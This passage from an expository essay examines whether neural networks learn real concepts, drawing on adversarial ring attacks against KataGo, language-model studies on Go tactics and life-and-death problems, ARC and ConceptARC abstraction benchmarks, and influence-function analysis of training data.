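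A simple shortage of examples doesn't explain this well either. Rings were rare in KataGo's original training, but in the second defence almost a fifth of the games were against an attacker that built them. The network may have needed more variety, since it played only one attacker per round. Finding new attackers took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might still work.

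An approximate concept with corrections for familiar rings seems to fit the evidence best. The shortage of rings would explain why the approximation arose and why ordinary training never removed it. This account also fits the partial success of the defences. Two of the attacks on the network from the second defence won most games at 512 visits but almost none at 4,096, whereas the original attack had quickly extended to higher visit counts. By contrast, a person can explain the danger to a novice in a few minutes, and the novice can then watch for rings of any size or shape.

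### Whether every learner should find the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that some concepts describe the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. The concept of a tree would be an example. If a learner started with a slightly wrong concept of a tree, further learning should move it towards the right one.

One participant argued that KataGo is evidence against the idea of natural concepts. A liberty is about as clear as a concept can be, Go has very simple rules, and KataGo had an enormous amount of practice. Yet it seems to have learned a concept that matches liberties in almost every normal game but differs just enough for a weak player to exploit. If a distorted concept is as easy to find as the true one, it makes little sense to call the true one natural.

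A reply in the same discussion was that there are two simple concepts here: the number of different empty points next to a group, and the sum we get by moving from stone to stone and adding liberties without recording where we have been. The first is simpler to define, but the second is simpler to compute, and programmers who forget to record the visited points make the same mistake by accident. Since ordinary games hardly ever distinguish the two, a network may learn whichever is slightly easier.

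Others argued for a weaker version of the hypothesis. One described KataGo as having almost learned the natural concept, and expected methods for making networks more robust to bring it closer. Another saw the attacks as part of the process, since each one reveals cases where the approximation is wrong. So far, the defences against the attacks offer only modest support for this, because KataGo improved on the rings it had already seen but did not become reliable on new ones.

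Results from other Go programs complicate the argument. Wu tested Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another program of the AlphaGo Zero type, on positions with rings and found that all three misjudged them badly. Tseng's transformer does too. These learners may have converged after all, but on an approximation. They were hardly independent, though, since they all learned in much the same way, from games between similar programs in which large rings were rare. We would need learners with very different training to find out whether learners in general arrive at this approximation. People are one such case, and they can avoid the mistake by counting the empty points around a ring one at a time and stopping when they get back to the first.

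## Language models that can define territory

A language model is a neural network that learns to continue text, and its training text includes many explanations of the rules of Go. When asked what territory is, it usually gives a correct definition, whereas a Go network cannot produce text. But Block's imaginary machine, which looks up stored conversations, could give the same definition. A correct answer therefore shows only that the model can reproduce a description of the concept. To find out whether it can also recognise and use territory, we have to test it on board positions.

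Three studies from 2025 and 2026 test language models on Go skills needed to work out who owns each point, such as noticing that a group is short of liberties and judging whether it will live. None of the studies tests ownership directly.

### Learning Go in words

In *Mixing Expert Knowledge*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) turned Qwen2.5, an open language model, into a Go player called LoGos. They made versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights.

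1. They collected more than ten million positions from games by strong players and had KataGo list up to ten good moves for each, with likely continuations.
2. They wrote these lists out as text. Each text named the player to move, went through several candidate moves and chose one.
3. They trained the model on these texts together with 100,000 Go comments and a large number of worked solutions to maths and programming problems.
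4. The model then practised choosing moves. Its reward depended on how highly KataGo ranked the move and on how well the model estimated the winning chances.

In a test on 1,000 positions, a move counted as correct if it was among KataGo's candidates. The larger LoGos scored 88.6 per cent, about the same as a KataGo network that imitates top amateurs and professionals. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3 per cent, o1-mini 27.3 and DeepSeek-R1 17.6. All three did far worse than a network that imitates beginners, which scored 67.4 per cent. These three are general models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how well current general models play.

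General reasoning skill alone was not enough. Models that skipped the Go texts and went straight to the practice stage never reached the beginner's score.

Several top amateur players also checked 226 of LoGos's responses. The move was correct in 218 of them, but only 121 of those had a correct explanation. Another 60 explanations were ambiguous and 37 were wrong, sometimes because LoGos misused a Go term. This is less surprising given that the training reward never depended on whether the explanation was true. So we can't assume that the words before a good move describe how the model found it.

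### Losing track of the board

LoGos at first received only a list of the moves played so far, with entries such as "141.X-J7" for a black stone at J7. To judge a corner, it had to work out from the list which stones remained there after captures. Its accuracy fell as games got longer. Ma and colleagues then added a 19x19 array showing the current board and repeated the training. With the array, accuracy stayed high even after 200 moves.

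Most of the decline therefore came from misreading the board rather than from a weaker grasp of Go. A Go network doesn't have this problem because it receives the board directly. When a language model misjudges a position, we first need to check that it can identify where the stones are, for example by asking it to list the liberties of a group.

### One stone and one liberty

An atari is a move that leaves an enemy group with a single liberty and so threatens to capture it. A move is sente if the opponent has to answer it. An atari on a valuable group is usually sente, but the opponent can ignore an atari on two unimportant stones and play somewhere better.

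Chen, Deng and Paullada (2026), in *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente*, built 1,000 pairs of boards from game records. The boards in each pair differ only in the location of one stone. A certain move is an atari on the first board but not on the second, where the relocated stone gives the threatened group an extra liberty. They tested the smaller version of LoGos after training it further to label moves with Go terms and estimate winning chances.

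The model labelled the move correctly on both boards in only 14.6 per cent of pairs. It answered "atari" for both boards in 58.1 per cent and for neither in 25.8 per cent. When its two labels did differ, they were almost always correct, which suggests that it had learned something about liberties. It also recognised 69.8 per cent of true ataris when the threatened group had two stones, but only 58.0 per cent when the group had five or more.

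The model was more likely to choose a move if it labelled it an atari, even when the move was unhelpful. On the second board of each pair, KataGo gives the move a winning chance of about 5 per cent on average, compared with 49 per cent for a good alternative. When the model wrongly labelled the bad move an atari and clearly preferred one of the two, it chose the bad move 90.8 per cent of the time. When it correctly gave a different label, it chose the bad move half the time. On 500 other boards, the move really was an atari but the opponent could safely ignore it. The model preferred this move in 73.1 per cent of cases when it recognised the atari and in 26.3 per cent when it didn't.

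The model had a clear preference on only about one board in ten, because most of its estimates were close to 0 or 100 per cent. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the label causes the preference. Still, the model seems to rate a threat to capture as good regardless of what the capture is worth, much like a person who can define atari and sente but always plays the atari.

This test can't distinguish a misread board from a faulty notion of liberties. A model that loses track of the relocated stone will give the same label twice, even if its notion of liberties is correct. Results from one small model are also weak evidence about larger or newer ones.

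### Life-and-death problems

*TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested general language models on 600 life-and-death problems. In one version of the test, the model chose the first move from four options. In the other, it had to find the move without any options. The easy problems suit weak amateurs and take about three moves to solve on average. The hard ones suit very strong amateurs and take about twelve. The table shows the percentage of correct first moves for some of the systems.

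| System | Easy, four options | Easy, no options | Hard, four options | Hard, no options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 33.0 | 19.0 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 4.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 16.0 | 32.0 | 6.3 |
| GLM-4.6V | 31.0 | 2.4 | 28.8 | 1.8 |
| Search without a network | 33.0 | 5.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 |
| KataGo with 200 visits | 97.0 | 49.0 | 58.0 | 43.0 |

None of the language models did much better on the hard problems than the 25 per cent or so expected from guessing among four options. Without options, only Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the easy ones. It was the newest Gemini model in the test, which included no GPT or Claude models. KataGo scored much lower without options, perhaps partly because it is trained to win the whole game and may choose a move elsewhere on the board. LoGos chose a move elsewhere when Bai and colleagues gave it one of the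 problems.

They also sorted a sample of the wrong answers by cause. Models misread the picture of the board fairly rarely. In other cases, a model read the position correctly but lost track of stones or liberties partway through a line of moves. The largest groups of errors came from poor search, where a model either never considered the right move or accepted a line that the opponent could refute.

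Kimi-K2.5's results also suggest that reading the starting position is not the main difficulty. On the easy multiple-choice problems, it scored between 47 and 57 per cent whether it received coordinates, a grid of numbers, a picture or a combination of these.

A model could have a notion of living and dead groups and still score low on such problems. Many human beginners know that two eyes make a group safe but can't see how to make them. A better test of the concept would use positions that need almost no search, such as the earlier 5x5 boards with and without the filled eye.

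Bai and colleagues ran a small test of invariance. They gave each model ten problems with four options each, then rotated, reflected or recoloured the boards. The models chose the equivalent move only 60.0 per cent of the time after a half-turn, 64.4 per cent after a reflection and 77.8 per cent after a swap of colours. They solved 26.7 per cent of the original problems and between 28.9 and 40.0 per cent of the altered versions, though they should have done best on the originals if they had memorised them. With so few problems, we can't read much into that difference, but the answers clearly depended on features of the board that don't matter.

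### Puzzles that the model hasn't seen

Many life-and-death problems come from old published collections, so a model may have read some of the solutions. François Chollet, who argues that deep networks interpolate, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019 to test reasoning on puzzles that a system cannot have memorized. Each task shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and the answer counts only if every cell is right. Language models usually receive the colours as digits.

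Here is a simple task of this kind. It has two examples.

```
before            after
3 3 3 0           3 3 3 0
3 0 3 0           3 4 3 0
3 3 3 0           3 3 3 0

before            after
3 3 3 0 3 3 3     3 3 3 0 3 3 3
3 0 0 0 3 0 3     3 0 0 0 3 4 3
3 3 3 0 3 3 3     3 3 3 0 3 3 3
```

The new grid is:

```
3 3 3 3 3 0
3 0 0 0 3 0
3 0 3 3 3 0
3 0 3 0 0 0
3 3 3 0 0 0
```

A person would probably say the rule is to fill every enclosed space with 4s. On the new grid, this fills the five cells inside the wall. But the examples also fit a narrower rule, which is to write a 4 wherever a 0 has a 3 on all four sides. This rule changes nothing on the new grid, because each enclosed 0 is next to another 0. The first rule requires something like flood fill, while the second only requires checking each cell and its four neighbors. A solver that used the narrower rule would also get the right answer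 on any new grid whose enclosed spaces were all single cells.

Scores on ARC rose quickly. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best program in a 2024 competition solved about 54 per cent of its hidden tasks. Soon afterwards, a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 solved 76 per cent of another restricted set at a low setting and 88 per cent at a high one. People averaged 64 per cent on a somewhat easier public set.

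We can take o3's result as evidence of abstraction, since a system that only copied the most similar stored grid would fail on most new tasks. In a December 2024 post, Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough". But he also suggested that o3 was searching through many possible chains of reasoning, and noted that OpenAI had trained the tested version on 75 per cent of the public training tasks. Search and practice on similar puzzles might therefore explain much of the score.

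Both explanations could be partly right. Practice might teach a model useful operations, such as filling or moving shapes, and search might combine them in new ways. The model would then have some general concepts, but perhaps only those that suit the puzzles it practised on.

### Replacing the digits

A model that has learned the ideas behind ARC should do equally well whichever symbols stand for the colours. Beger and colleagues tested this by replacing the ten digits with other characters, such as "!" for 0 and "?" for 1. They ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice on the original benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, and on its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2.

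| Benchmark and run | Digits | Other symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, first run | 77.2% | 63.2% |
| ARC-AGI-1, second run | 80.8% | 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2, first run | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-2, second run | 23.5% | 13.5% |

Accuracy dropped in every comparison, although the tasks were otherwise the same. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has made GPT-5.2 depend on the usual digits. That may well be right, but grids of punctuation marks might also be harder for a model to read for reasons unrelated to ARC. They could check this by asking the model to copy such grids.

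On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its score, so most of its success did not depend on the digits. On ARC-AGI-2, it lost about a quarter of its score in the first run and more than two fifths in the second. Beger and colleagues call the study preliminary. They used only a medium reasoning setting, and newer models have succeeded GPT-5.2, so these scores don't show what the best current systems can do.

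### The rule behind a right answer

Several rules can fit the same examples, so a correct grid doesn't tell us which rule a model used. Beger and colleagues therefore asked models to state their rule as well as draw the answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts, including "inside and outside". *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) explains that ARC itself might be too hard to be useful for research. Even on these simpler puzzles, Mitchell found a large gap between people and GPT-4 in *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023).

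By 2025 the gap had closed, at least for puzzles in text form. OpenAI's o3 solved 77.1 per cent of 480 test grids, while people solved 73 per cent. Beger and colleagues then compared the stated rules with the ones the puzzle designers intended. In one task, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, used the colour digits to break ties, and removed the first two. Because the digits are arbitrary labels, this rule fits all the examples only by accident, and it gave the wrong answer on the test grid.

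About 27 per cent of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 19 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7 per cent for people. The human figure is less certain, because Beger and colleagues could not classify about a fifth of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

The people also saw pictures, so no digits could mislead them. Someone given a grid of numbers might also try sorting them. The comparison is therefore a little unfair to the models, but it shows that a high score can overstate how often a model uses the intended concept.

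A stated rule could also be made up after the answer, like LoGos's explanations. Beger and colleagues checked this and found that the answer followed the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. However, when they ran the models three times on 48 of the test grids, the type of rule stayed the same in all three runs only about 55 per cent of the time.

The results for pictures were almost the reverse. With images, o3 solved only 5.6 per cent of the grids. When it could also write and run Python programs, it solved 29.2 per cent and stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent. The models often got the size of the grid wrong, so they sometimes understood the puzzle but couldn't read or draw it accurately. Measuring accuracy alone would have missed concepts that the models could state correctly.

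Beger and colleagues did not repeat the rule analysis with newer models. A more accurate model could use the intended rules more often, or it could be better at finding rules that happen to work.

### Ten grids for every rule

A model that has found the right rule should be able to apply it repeatedly. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the 16 ConceptARC concepts, with any number of grids per puzzle. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids.

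The best language model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5 per cent of the test grids. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles, but all ten in only 23 per cent. A benchmark with a single test grid per puzzle would have hidden this inconsistency. On "inside and outside", the concept closest to territory, Gemma-4-31B scored highest, at 61.3 per cent.

Some of these failures may be drawing mistakes, since one wrong cell makes a whole grid wrong. Most of the puzzles were solvable, since at least one model solved all ten grids for 69 per cent of them. Mondorf and colleagues tested only models with publicly available weights, and the strongest commercial models might be more consistent.

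They also trained a much smaller network, with 18 million weights, on the puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved 17.6 per cent of the test grids. With 24 examples, it solved 77.4 per cent and got all ten grids right in 58.3 per cent of the puzzles, which was better than any of the language models. This supports the view that practice on similar cases can produce high scores. But the small network needed many examples of each rule, while the language models had to work out the rule from three.

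Mondorf and colleagues then examined Qwen3.5-27B's internal representations of the puzzles. They compared one puzzle with a second that requires the same action, such as recolouring or moving an object, and a third that requires a different one. In a middle layer, the first puzzle's internal state was closer to the second's than to the third's 73.4 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. When they grouped the puzzles by concept instead, the figure was 64.5 per cent. The result for actions hardly changed when they compared only puzzles that looked alike, so appearance doesn't explain most of it.

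The model therefore seems to have fairly general representations of what to do to a grid, and weaker ones of ideas like "inside". This resembles the Othello models that treated different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both. But nobody has yet changed these representations to see whether the answers change, so we don't know whether the model uses them to solve the puzzles.

### Which documents an answer depends on

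We can also ask where in the training data an answer came from, instead of altering a problem. Laura Ruis and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), using language models with 7 and 35 billion weights. They estimated how much each answer's probability would change if a given training document had counted for more. The calculation compares the answer's gradient with the document's, much as Domingos's kernel compares the gradients for two boards, and corrects for how changes to different weights interact.

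The search covered a sample of five million training documents. For factual questions, the most influential documents often contained the answer, and answers to different questions depended on different documents. For simple maths problems, such as finding the slope of a line, the most influential documents usually didn't contain the answer, but they often contained formulas or code for solving that type of problem. The same documents tended to influence the answers to many problems of the same type.

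This counts against the idea that the models solved the maths problems by looking up stored answers. They seem to have learned a method from examples of its use. However, five million documents are only a small part of the training data, so some answers may have been elsewhere in it. The two models are also much weaker than current ones, which may rely on their training data differently.

The same technique could help with territory. We expect a model's definition of territory to depend on pages that explain the rules of Go. If its score for a new board depended mainly on pages with similar boards, the model would be working much like the lookup player. If the score depended on pages about flood fill, or on worked examples of counting, the model would probably have learned a method, which we could test on boards with gaps, rings and distant eyes.
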